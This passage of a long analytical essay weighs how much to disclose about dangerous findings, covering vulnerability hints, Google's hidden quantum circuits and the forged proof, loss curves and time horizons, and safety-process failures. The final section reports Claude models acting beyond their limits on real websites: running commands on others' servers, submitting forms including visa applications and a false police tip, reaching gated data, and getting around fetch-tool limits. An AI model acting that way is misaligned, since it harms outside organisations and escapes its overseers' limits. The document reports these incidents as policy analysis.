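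The harm from such a hint depends on how long the attacker's search takes compared with the repair. The WordPress search in July took a little over ten hours of model time. At most 38 hours passed between the forum post and the PHP repair, which was enough time for a search of that length, although PHP may well be harder to search and the best models for the job were not open to everyone. If the same post had appeared in August, attackers would have had ten weeks. Anthropic's ledger needs even more protection because the public may not learn a project's name until 135 days after Anthropic reports the flaw. If the ledger gave the names at the start, an attacker could pick a project with a flaw rated critical and pay something like the OpenBSD price for a thorough search, with months to spare.

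A hint is much safer when the repair is only hours away, and it can be useful then. InfoQ describes operators who spent the day of the PHP release working out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the repaired version, and how to tell that it had installed. They could have done much of this the day before. PHP's developers could have planned a short public notice for October 20, naming the software and the hour of the repair. Leaving out the affected versions would have given attackers less to search with, and operators would have lost little because almost every version in use needed the repair.

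## Google's hidden quantum circuits: a secret that lasted two months

Readers had to wait months to learn whether each of Anthropic's hash commitments referred to a real flaw. In March 2026 a team at Google tried a technique that offers immediate evidence that a dangerous method exists without revealing the method. The danger came from quantum computing, not AI, but the case is still a useful test of the technique because the team published exact figures, and within about two months outsiders had both forged the proof and rebuilt the method.

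### The cost of breaking a key

Elliptic curve cryptography protects Bitcoin, web traffic, encrypted messages and electronic passports. Each user has a private key, which is a secret number, and a public key that is easy to compute from it. No ordinary computer can recover the private key from the public key in any useful time, but a large enough quantum computer could, using an algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994. Nobody has built one that large, so defenders want to know how large it would have to be and how long it would take to find a private key.

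Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) reported two designs in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*. One needs at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other needs at most 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates. A qubit is the quantum counterpart of a bit, and a logical qubit is one that the machine protects from errors by spreading it over hundreds of physical qubits. The number of logical qubits roughly determines how big the machine must be. Toffoli gates are resource-intensive operations that largely determine how long it must run. The fastest earlier design needed about 200 million gates and about twice as many qubits.

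The team estimated that a machine with fewer than half a million physical qubits could run either design. SecurityWeek's *Google Slashes Quantum Resource Requirements for Breaking Cryptocurrency Encryption* puts the previous figure at roughly 10 million and notes that even the new one is beyond today's hardware. The faster design would take about 18 minutes. Half of that work doesn't depend on the victim's key, so a thief could do it in advance and finish about nine minutes after seeing the key.

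Nine minutes matters because Bitcoin records payments in blocks that arrive at random, ten minutes apart on average. The payer's public key is visible while a payment waits, and the thief can steal the money if no block arrives first. Under idealised assumptions, the chance of that is

e^(−9/10) ≈ 0.41.

Litecoin, a relative of Bitcoin, has blocks 2.5 minutes apart, and there the chance is below 3%.

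### Why the team withheld the circuits

A quantum circuit is a list of operations for a quantum computer to carry out. Google's researchers had published all the details of their earlier work on breaking RSA, another widely used form of encryption. This time they kept the circuits secret because they thought quantum computing had advanced far enough for detailed designs to help a future attacker.

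They argued that defenders could manage without the circuits. The lasting remedy is to switch to post-quantum cryptography, which uses mathematical problems that quantum computers are not known to solve quickly, and engineers can make that switch without the details of the attack. Their employers need to know how urgent the switch is. If the public estimate of how large a quantum computer an attack would need is too high, people may put it off until there is no time for an orderly change. Google restated its 2029 target for migrating in its announcement, Babbush and Neven's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (2026). It had also consulted the US government, and it urged other research teams to follow its example.

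By the test from the lock example, this was a good case for leaving out the method. The running time even helps defenders choose temporary protections, as the difference between Bitcoin and Litecoin shows. But an estimate without supporting evidence would have been hard to trust. Cryptocurrencies depend on public confidence, so an unfounded scare can do damage by itself. The team wanted to give sceptics something they could check.

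### How the proof worked

A zero-knowledge proof establishes a claim without revealing the secret behind it. A simple one needs only a locked room. Suppose the company that can open the electronic lock wants to prove this to a regulator without revealing its method. The regulator writes a long random number on a slip of paper, locks it in a room and waits in the street. If the company comes back with the number, it must have got in. After a few rounds with new numbers, the regulator is sure the company can open the lock but has learned nothing about the method.

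That would convince only the regulator who was there. Google needed a proof that strangers could check later on their own computers, so the team wrote a public program that takes a secret circuit as its input. The program simulates the circuit, which an ordinary computer can do in this case, and compares the circuit's answers with the correct ones. It also counts the qubits and gates, and stops with an error if an answer is wrong or a count exceeds the stated limit. A tool called SP1 then produced a short proof that the program had run to the end on some input, without revealing the input.

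The circuit in the proof performs only one step of the attack, called point addition. Google proved that it had one circuit for this step with at most 1,175 qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates, and another with at most 1,425 qubits and 2.1 million gates. Both gave correct answers on all 9,024 sampled inputs. The full attack repeats the step 28 times and looks up some stored values each time, so for the first circuit the total is

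28 × (2,700,000 + 3 × 2¹⁶) ≈ 81 million gates,

which fits under the published limit of 90 million.

The program derived the test inputs from the circuit itself, so Google couldn't simply pick easy ones. If a circuit failed on more than 1% of all possible inputs, its chance of passing every test would be less than

0.99⁹⁰²⁴ ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁴⁰.

Rarer errors can get through, especially if someone keeps making harmless changes to the circuit until they get a set of tests it passes. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest that used the same number of tests. Its best circuit in July passed them all but failed on 0.19% of a separate sample. A circuit with that failure rate would pass a random set only about once in 34 million tries. Such errors do little to reduce the danger, since Shor's algorithm still works if a small share of the answers is wrong.

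The proof doesn't cover the half-million physical qubits or the nine minutes. Those figures depend on assumptions about future hardware. The team stated these assumptions openly, so other specialists can dispute them without seeing the circuits.

### A forged proof with better numbers

The security company Trail of Bits published *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* two weeks after Google's paper. Keegan Ryan, a researcher there, had produced a proof that Google's program accepted, for a circuit with no Toffoli gates and 1,164 qubits, fewer than either of Google's circuits.

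Ryan's input exploited bugs in the checking program, and he had made no discovery about quantum computing. One bug made the program miss the resource-intensive gates when it counted, and another let the circuit do things that no quantum circuit can do. The real count was about six million gates. An expert would have dismissed a count of zero, but Ryan could have made the program report any number, including a believable one.

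Google fixed the bugs, and Trail of Bits stressed that they did not affect the scientific claims. But until the fix, someone with no useful circuit could have produced a proof as convincing as Google's. Anyone who believed the claim in those two weeks was relying on the researchers' reputation, which the proof was supposed to make unnecessary. Trail of Bits concluded that zero-knowledge systems move trust from scientific experts to programming languages, compilers and cryptographers. A minister or a bank may find these no easier to judge.

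Ryan found the bugs only because Google's team had published the checking program with good instructions. This let outsiders inspect the test while the circuits stayed hidden. Babbush and colleagues admitted that the proof has one weakness nobody can patch. The proof itself relies on elliptic curves, so someone with a large quantum computer could forge it.

### Schrottenloher rebuilds the circuits

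On June 1, André Schrottenloher of Inria, the French computer science institute, published circuits that need similar resources to Google's, along with the code. *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) compares the two sets of circuits. The totals below use the formula above and add 16 qubits for the full attack.

| Circuit | Qubits, one step | Toffoli gates, one step | Qubits, full attack | Toffoli gates, full attack |
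|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, fewer qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million | 1,191 | 81 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million | 1,208 | 72 million |
| Google, fewer gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million | 1,441 | 64 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million | 1,462 | 58 million |

Schrottenloher's circuits need about 1.5% more qubits and roughly a tenth fewer gates than Google's. Google's figures are upper limits, so its actual circuits may be slightly better than the table shows. These differences are too small to matter for planning a defence.

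He took his main idea from Google. *Verifiable Quantum Advantage via Optimized DQI Circuits* (Khattar, Shutty and colleagues, 2025) had described a way to do some computationally demanding arithmetic in less memory. The paper was about using quantum computers for optimisation, but Khattar and colleagues noted in the abstract that the improvements also applied to Shor's algorithm for this kind of problem. The paper came out in October 2025, nearly six months before the proof, and four of its authors also worked on the March paper.

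Craig Gidney, who belonged to both teams, congratulated Schrottenloher the same day. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) admits that the team knew anyone could uncover the secret by reading its earlier papers and had not expected it to last the year. He compares secrets to lies, because keeping one means keeping others. To hide the circuits properly, Google would also have had to withhold the October paper, which contained a technique that had a harmless purpose.

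Two months is therefore a poor measure of how long a zero-knowledge proof can protect a secret, because Google had published the most important part of its own secret before the trial began.

### Gidney's three objections

Gidney now thinks that "we should just publish openly", and he gives three reasons to expect such proofs to fail even when earlier papers offer no clues.

He argues first that refusing to share a solution draws attention to it. Quantum computing is a small field, and he thinks wide publicity could get a hundred times as many people working on a problem. His example is that Google's paper was prompting people to set up a public challenge to improve point-addition circuits. The contest that Long and colleagues describe did attract more than a hundred contributors, many of them using AI agents.

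But the effect of the secrecy is hard to separate from the effect of the news itself. A way to steal Bitcoin with fewer resources would have attracted attention however it was published. In *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave similar prominence to a Caltech result published normally that same week. Schrottenloher also didn't need the publicity to find the subject. He had recently co-written a paper on attacking the same encryption with very few qubits, according to Ivezic (2026) in *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved*.

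Gidney's second objection is that knowing a solution exists makes it easier to find. He recalls the mathematician George Dantzig, who solved two open problems in statistics because he mistook them for homework. Aaronson had made the same prediction about Google's circuits in April. A commenter on his post mentioned a 2017 attack on ordinary encryption that someone reconstructed within a week of hearing it existed.

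The published figures showed that a solution existed, but they also revealed something about how it worked. Ryan could tell from the qubit count that Google must have avoided a particular memory requirement in one standard approach. A precise measurement can rule out some methods and so reveal part of what the author meant to withhold.

But the contest suggests that this help has limits. Its entrants started from a design with 2,715 qubits and reduced it to about 2,002, although Google had announced in March that fewer than 1,200 was possible. They reached 1,168 only after adopting the approach that Khattar and colleagues had introduced and Schrottenloher had adapted. The test was imperfect, because people who can read a published solution have little reason to look for their own. Still, the idea seems to have helped them much more than knowing that some idea would work.

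The third objection is that publishing a proof reveals whom to threaten for the secret. Gidney calls this "rubber-hose cryptanalysis", the cryptographers' joke term for beating people until they give up their secrets. He thinks the danger applies mainly once large quantum computers exist, when it would be idiotic to announce that you alone know a much more efficient attack. In 2026 the circuits were of no immediate use to anyone who extorted them. An author could also publish such a proof anonymously, since the mathematics doesn't depend on who wrote it, but after Ryan's forgery many readers would want to know who the author was.

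Only the third objection directly favours publication over a proof, because nobody has a reason to use violence to get a secret that has already been published. The other two also apply to a full paper, which draws attention, shows that a solution exists and reveals the method. For those two to support open publication, Gidney has to assume that the secret would soon have come out anyway and that openness has benefits of its own.

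### Was two months worth anything?

The two months of secrecy can't have prevented an attack, because no machine could have run the circuits. Secrecy would have protected people only if it had lasted until someone had such a machine, or had slowed someone's work on one. Google's migration target is 2029, so even delaying an attacker by two months would have added little to the time left to migrate.

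The secrecy didn't hurt defenders much either, because they had the estimate from the first day and could start replacing their encryption without the circuits. The best argument for Google's decision is that it could publish the circuits later but could never take them back. Gidney puts the chance of a dangerous quantum computer within years at between 10% and 50%. Given that uncertainty, it was reasonable to try withholding the circuits first, especially since some hardware makers might not be able to change their products in time.

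Aaronson had at first thought of the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, who worked out in 1940 how much uranium a bomb would need and did not publish the result. The security experts he most respected disagreed. They told him that their field had decades of experience with such decisions and that the answer was to publish. Doing so might frighten people who still relied on vulnerable systems, but that fear might be useful.

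Open circuits also keep the estimate current. Ivezic argues that security teams can now rely on figures that others have reproduced. By July 26 the contest's best circuit needed 1,151 qubits and about 1.3 million gates, though for a simplified version of the step. Long and colleagues then adapted it to suit the full attack, which raised the requirements to 1,162 qubits and about 1.7 million gates for each step, still fewer of both than either of Google's circuits. The counting methods differ somewhat, and nobody had yet assembled the complete attack, but the estimates are clearly falling. Babbush and colleagues had worried that defenders would overestimate the resources an attack needs, and by September their own figures were too high. Attackers can read the better designs too, but they still lack a machine to run them, so defenders probably gain more for now.

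Google could have made its original decision easier to defend by setting a date for releasing the circuits. Trail of Bits points out that computer security researchers normally disclose flaws eventually, often 30 days after a fix is available. Google compared its case to hardware flaws, which justify longer delays, but it gave no date.

### Which reasons apply to AI

The second objection probably matters most for AI findings that a computer can check. Contestants could test each new circuit automatically, so AI agents could make many small improvements. Long and colleagues limit their claims to problems where solutions can be checked this way. Software flaws are similar, since an AI model can keep trying until an attack works. A claim about a dangerous virus helps a searcher less, because each attempt needs laboratory work.

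Extra attention does the most harm when few people were already looking. A company that announces a secret weakness in an obscure industrial controller may prompt many people to search for it, whereas many people already look for weaknesses in leading AI models. Gidney's third reason, that the holder of a secret may be threatened, is stronger for a working way around a model's safeguards than it was for Google's circuits, because the former could be used today. But when the danger is in a company's own model, everybody can guess who knows the details, even without a published proof.

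Schrottenloher could reconstruct the circuits so quickly because researchers in the field publish their methods. Outsiders have less to work from when an AI company says little about how it trains its models, although a rival may still make the same discovery independently.

A zero-knowledge proof also needs a statement that a program can check, such as "this secret input makes the software fail." Babbush and colleagues cite earlier researchers who proposed proofs of that kind and tried them on known flaws. Such proofs might suit some of the unpatched flaws in Anthropic's ledger, where a hash can't show that a flaw is real. No program can check whether a model would help a novice grow a dangerous virus, so readers of that claim still have to rely on test scores and people who have seen the evidence.

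## Publishing trends and timelines in place of methods

A company can also warn people about AI by publishing how fast something is changing, which is the second level of detail in the lock example. A chart of AI progress wouldn't help anyone make a weapon or break into a network. But it can show a rival company where to spend its money, and if that speeds up the rival's work, everyone has less time to prepare.

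### OpenAI's loss curve

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow down together. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) points out that he left open how to measure their speed. On November 22 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a way to do so in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), and published the kind of figures that AI companies usually keep private.

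The suggested measure was pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, when a model reads an enormous amount of text and learns to predict the next token. To measure the loss, the company gives the model text it has never seen and records the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. As Raschka explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026), the company then takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results:

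loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n.

If a model gave probabilities of 50%, 90%, 10% and 40% to four tokens, its loss on them, also called log-perplexity, would be about 1.0. A perfect predictor would score zero.

OpenAI measured the loss on a fixed sample of its own source code that it had kept out of training. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99. An unreleased internal model had reached 0.732, according to the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 in *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732* (2026). A model would score about 0.99 if it gave the right token a 37% chance every time, and 0.732 if that chance were 48%.

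The chart plotted these scores against dates but did not show what advances produced them. Raschka would have liked a plot of the same scores against training compute. Without that, readers can't tell how much of the improvement came from bigger training runs and how much from better methods. Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the measurement, because the test data are private code.

### From thirteen models to a factor of seven

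Two days later METR, a non-profit organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published an analysis. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, took the scores of the 13 models and fitted two straight lines that meet at a break. The break fell in February 2026. Before it, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year, and after it by about 0.156 a year, so the acceleration is

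0.156 / 0.022 ≈ 7.1.

The calculation excludes OpenAI's unreleased model, so the result does not depend on a model that nobody outside the company has used.

METR found this striking because, under the usual scaling laws, each tenfold increase in training computation reduces loss by less than the one before. A company whose training runs grow at a steady rate should therefore see its curve flatten.

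The factor of seven is less certain than the break because it comes from dividing by a very small number, so a small error in the early scores changes it a lot. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions one possible error. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the chart may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer cut the same code into 3% fewer tokens, each token would carry slightly more text and be slightly harder to predict. This would raise a loss of 0.95 by about 0.03 even if the model had not changed, which is more than a year of progress at the old rate. Correcting for it would raise the old rate to about 0.030 a year and reduce the factor from seven to about five. Companies can avoid the problem by measuring loss per character instead of per token.

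The same article reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the whole shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. The article's author doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the sample of code is small. The steeper line also covers only about nine months of releases.

Even if the numbers are right, a sevenfold acceleration in loss is not the same as a sevenfold acceleration in what AI can do. Loss doesn't reflect the second stage of training, in which reinforcement learning rewards the model for solving problems. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. The loss of OpenAI's models also barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, though the models became considerably more capable.

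On December 5, METR offered a possible explanation for why the loss curve bends in 2026 while two indexes built from test results, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's own MCI, do not. It suggested that models differ in how much they gain from producing more tokens before they answer. The Swedish news site Techkoll, in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), stresses that this is a hypothesis from a note that METR reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports. Under this hypothesis, if longer reasoning supplied most of the gains until 2025 and pretraining supplied more of them afterwards, an index that reflects both could keep climbing at the same rate.

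In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, thinks METR overlooked the obvious explanation, that OpenAI fell behind and then caught up. gw recalls that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research bearing fruit at once. On this account, the slow line and the steep line are both misleading. gw treats this as the explanation that others have to beat, not as certain. If gw is right, the curve should flatten once the backlog is gone, whereas it should stay steep if AI is speeding up the research.

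### What a regulator and a rival learn

Pachocki wanted companies to agree on common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each company would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. To see how useful the curve is for planning, suppose the next limit were 0.70. The estimate of how long OpenAI would take to get there from 0.732 depends on which account of past progress one accepts.

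| Assumed pace | Fall in loss per year | Time to reach 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| METR's line before February 2026 | 0.022 | 17 months |
| Average since GPT-3.5 | about 0.065 | 6 months |
| METR's line after February 2026 | 0.156 | 2½ months |

A regulator who needs a year to hire specialists and write rules would be ready in time only in the first case. The regulator can know this without knowing how OpenAI trains its models. It is a good reason to start now, since the downside of being early is some wasted preparation.

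The curve is much less useful for deciding what to prepare for. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. A regulator can estimate when OpenAI's loss will reach 0.70, but needs tests like AISI's to find out whether a model at 0.70 could run a cyberattack that a model at 0.73 could not. Measuring loss on a sample of code is also a problem. Raschka mentions the share of code in the training data as one of the dull choices that improve pretraining, and a company could lower its loss on code by raising that share, without improving much at anything else.

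Pachocki conceded that the figures show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands, but thought the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this. Competitors learn that pretraining, which some had dismissed, is producing gains again, and that an unreleased model is well ahead of the released ones, but not what caused the improvement. Without OpenAI's code, they can't place their own models on its scale. That protects OpenAI, but it also prevents a regulator from applying the same limit to two companies until both have measured their models on the same text. An independent assessor could keep that text secret, run every company's models on it and publish the results as an attestation.

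On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, answered with Anthropic's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool with serious drawbacks as a limit. One is that a company held back in pretraining would have a reason to push harder on reinforcement learning, which brings its own alignment problems. The company could also use the wait to find better training methods, then jump ahead when the limit lifted.

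### Google DeepMind's private index

Google DeepMind published a conclusion about the pace of its AI progress but withheld the measurements behind it. In October 2026 it released a safety and security report on its new model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), the company had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above that trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

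Six weeks later the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to tell the Financial Times something different. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the speed of their release. He did not suggest that AI was doing this alone, and said that people would keep oversight.

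Both statements could be true. Suppose the index used to rise by ten points a year, but progress has become harder and people working alone would now manage only seven. If AI contributes the other three, the index still rises by ten, so AI is a major factor even though progress hasn't sped up. The pace may also have changed between the two statements, since Google released three more Gemini 4 models after Argon and the October report could not have covered them. Kavukcuoglu may also have been talking partly about how often Google releases models, which may have little to do with how good they are. Finally, a company has reasons to sound calm in a safety report and to emphasize its success in a newspaper interview.

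Publishing the index would settle some of this. If the later models lie well above the old trend, the pace has changed. But readers could not tell from the index what would have happened without AI's help, so the example of the seven points and the three would look like ordinary steady progress. To rule that case out, they would need to know how much computing power and staff time Google used for each model, and how much work AI saved. A company could publish these as rough percentages, which would reveal very little about its methods.

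The public ECI is a poor substitute. Epoch AI, the research group that maintains it, scores Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) at 144.6 and Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) at 153.1, a rise of 8.4 points in under eight months. Each score is uncertain by about two points either way, so the margin on the difference is about three points if the errors are independent. Google's pace would have to change by more than a third before anyone could detect it from two such scores.

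People who have the same scores still disagree about what they show. Epoch AI found that capabilities accelerated on three of four measures around the time reasoning models arrived in 2024. The fourth measure allows only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, which may be why recent training has raised scores on it less. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, breaks the ECI down by company and finds that OpenAI's models roughly doubled their pace in 2024 and Anthropic's did so in late 2025. Many people attribute Anthropic's speed-up to AI agents that help with programming. Nobody had offered that explanation for OpenAI's, because agents were not good enough in 2024. nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's speed-up shouldn't be the result of the same change in training, made a year later. The two explanations lead to very different forecasts, because a company can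 adopt a new kind of training only once, while help from AI agents could keep growing.

### A ceiling on Anthropic's computing

Kaplan's post also showed how much a company can correct by publishing one rough number. Outsiders use a model's price, its speed and the company's chip supply to estimate how much computation went into training it. Kaplan wrote that these estimates had typically been too high for Claude. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

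An upper bound on training compute reveals less than an exact figure. If a developer says only that it used less than 10²⁶ operations, the true number could be 10²⁵ or 9 × 10²⁵, so a rival can't work out the model's size or how long training took. The bound still shows that an outside estimate of 3 × 10²⁶ is at least three times too high.

The number matters to regulators because California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If Kaplan's figure covers every stage of training, some of the most capable models of 2026 fall below the threshold meant to identify them. Lawmakers who relied on the outside estimates would not have known this. A METR employee quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase said of OpenAI's chart that loss is a better guide than computation, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computation more efficiently.

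But the ceiling may encourage a rival with few chips. Before December, such a company might have thought the frontier was out of its reach. Now it knows that 10²⁶ operations can be enough, given the right methods. Kaplan credited algorithmic progress, which he wrote has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, but he didn't say which algorithms were involved. All this still rests on Anthropic's word, though an outside assessor with access to the training records could check the ceiling fairly easily.

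### Time horizons

METR designed its time-horizon measure so that anyone could understand the result, unlike a loss of 0.732, which means nothing to most people. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks and records how long they take. It also gives the same tasks to an AI model and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. In January 2026, AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with METR's David Rein, quoted a 50% time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. This means the model had an even chance of completing tasks that take a person that long, not that it worked for almost five hours.

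METR first estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months. Its later update, described in *METR Time Horizons*, put the doubling time for models released in 2025 at about three and a half months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. A minister can use these rates to project a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes one year ahead. The slower rate gives about 16 hours, or two days of a person's work, and the faster one gives about 52 hours, which is more than a working week.

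Those are projections, and such long horizons have become difficult to measure directly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds in the rest of its title that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure". To find where a model starts to fail, METR needs tasks that the model fails. If the horizon is 200 hours, each of those tasks takes a skilled person at least five weeks, and that work has to be paid for.

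The choice of 50% also flatters the models. METR fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, which one can write as

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where t is the length of the task, h the time horizon and b a number that sets how steeply success falls. If b were 0.8, a model with a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 51 minutes. An employer who needs reliable work would care more about the 51 minutes.

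METR's tasks are mostly in software, and a computer can usually mark them, but real work is messier. METR's *Notes* include a finding from March 2026 that software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a popular benchmark's automatic tests. In the same month, Alexander Barry examined how much METR's estimates depend on its modelling choices.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the broadest attack. OpenAI and Google have published data on how long a task AI can handle in real work at each company. Naam finds that, at 80% success, the horizons other people have extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's, and that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict. This is a strong argument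 against using the chart to forecast when AI will do a researcher's job. It is a weaker argument against the measure itself, because the figures Naam criticises were converted from ECI scores and not measured by METR. A steady trend on clean tasks can also still warn of danger when the harmful task is fairly clean. Breaking into a computer, for example, is closer to METR's tasks than running a research project is.

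### The o1 charts and DeepSeek

The best argument against publishing trends comes from OpenAI's September 2024 announcement of o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. The announcement, *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), contained two charts of o1's accuracy on a mathematics competition for American school students. They showed accuracy rising with the computation used for reinforcement learning and with the computation the model used to think about each question. OpenAI left the numbers off both computation axes, said little about the training, and hid o1's full reasoning from users.

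On January 20, 2025, 130 days later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 and let anyone download it. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports that the model scored 79.8% on the same competition, against 79.2% for o1, and describes how the company trained it. The paper credits o1 as the first to improve results by lengthening the model's reasoning. OpenAI's secret had lasted about four months, twice as long as Google's secret about its quantum circuits.

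The charts probably did little to cause this, because p in the burglar's arithmetic was already high. OpenAI released a preview of o1 on the day it announced the model, so anybody could see that it reasoned for longer and got better answers. The text of the announcement also named the class of method, reinforcement learning. In February 2024, DeepSeek had already published a paper about mathematics containing the reinforcement learning algorithm it later used for R1. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) had shown a month before o1 that letting a model compute for longer could help more than making it bigger.

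The charts showed accuracy still climbing as OpenAI multiplied the computation, which is what a manager most wants to know before paying for an expensive experiment. A lab that saw only the product might have thought that a little extra reasoning helped a little. The charts may well have led DeepSeek to spend the money sooner, if it had not already decided to. DeepSeek still had to search for a method that worked. Its paper lists two well-known approaches that it tried without success, one that rewarded each step of the reasoning and one that searched through possible steps as a chess program does. Gidney's point that knowing a solution exists makes it easier to find applies here, but that knowledge came mainly from the product.

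OpenAI's 2026 chart gives a rival less useful information than the o1 charts did because it plots results against dates instead of computation. Plotting results against computation shows a rival that computation is worth buying. With dates, the chart shows only that somebody is making progress, which is most of what a regulator needs to know but doesn't help a competitor much. Raschka's request for the same plot with training computation on the horizontal axis is reasonable for a researcher, but that version would also help DeepSeek the most.

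### Christiano's argument for sharing

In July 2023 Paul Christiano, who then ran the Alignment Research Center, from which METR grew, defended this kind of openness in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*. He accepted that sharing information about what models can do would probably attract investment and speed up the field, but still thought it reduced the risk from powerful AI. He argued that people who understand current systems make better decisions about safety and policy and are less likely to be surprised.

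The other half of Christiano's argument concerns the speed-up itself. Christiano was writing about agents, which are built by giving a language model tools and letting it work through a task in steps. If existing models could do much more than anyone had got them to do, somebody would eventually find out. Christiano preferred that this happen early, while the models were weak, because unused abilities may otherwise build up and appear all at once when someone applies a better technique to a stronger model. Christiano also thought that agents working in steps people can read seemed safer than a single larger model whose work nobody can follow.

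The objection to publishing trends is that competitors read the same reports as regulators and act on them much faster. DeepSeek needed 130 days to match o1, and few legislatures pass a law in that time. If a published trend leads companies to start a training run a year earlier, the public learns of the danger but has a year less to deal with it. Companies under competitive pressure may also cut their safety testing short.

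The weight this deserves depends on whether rivals would have known anyway. In 2023, many investors doubted that language models could do useful work on their own, so a report that they could was news. By late 2026, every large AI company was already spending as much as it could on better models, so OpenAI's curve could hardly increase their spending, though it could still shift money from reinforcement learning back to pretraining. The curve was most likely to change minds outside the industry. A legislator could reasonably have believed that progress in pretraining had stopped, because it had nearly stopped between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

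## Reporting that a safety process failed

A process failure is a breakdown in how an organisation tests, decides, monitors or reports, and it is often the easiest thing to disclose safely. For example, a report that a company skipped a safety test gives a rival nothing to copy and usually gives an attacker very little to use, whereas a published trend can help a rival decide where to spend its money.

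Suppose the company that tests door locks has promised that two people will check every model before it goes on sale. An employee reports that between March and May the company released three named models after only one check, and that the head of testing knew. The owner can see whether her lock is one of the three. The regulator can demand the test records and count the signatures without knowing anything about locks. The researcher learns to put less trust in the company's results from those months. The burglar learns that three locks had less testing than usual, but he still has all 100 routes to try on each.

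Describing a safety failure is more dangerous before anyone has fixed it. For example, a report that nobody watches a building's alarms on Sundays would help burglars choose when to break in. Once somebody has started watching the alarms, the past failure can be published safely as a criticism of management.

### Anthropic's report of October 9

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes actions that Claude models should not have taken on real websites. It sorts them into four categories: running commands on someone else's server, submitting sensitive forms, reaching data that required a token or a fee, and getting around limits on Claude's own tool for fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to U.S. federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the White House, and judged that the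 cases had minimal real-world impact.

Anthropic left the organisations' names and some details of each case out of the report, partly at the organisations' request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) lists some of the systems involved as Anthropic described them: a university's server, a local government's property map and a state agency's public dashboard. A reader can tell from this what kind of organisation was affected, but each description fits many organisations.

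Withholding the websites' names makes less sense in the cases involving forms. Anybody can fill in a public form, so naming the website exposes no technical weakness. Two of the names also came out almost at once. The Philadelphia police identified their own site, and *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) quotes a State Department official who said that an Anthropic model had submitted 19 visa applications in August and one in May. The department processed none of them, and nobody had broken into its systems. These applications seem to be the ones that Anthropic's report describes as forms submitted to an unnamed government website.

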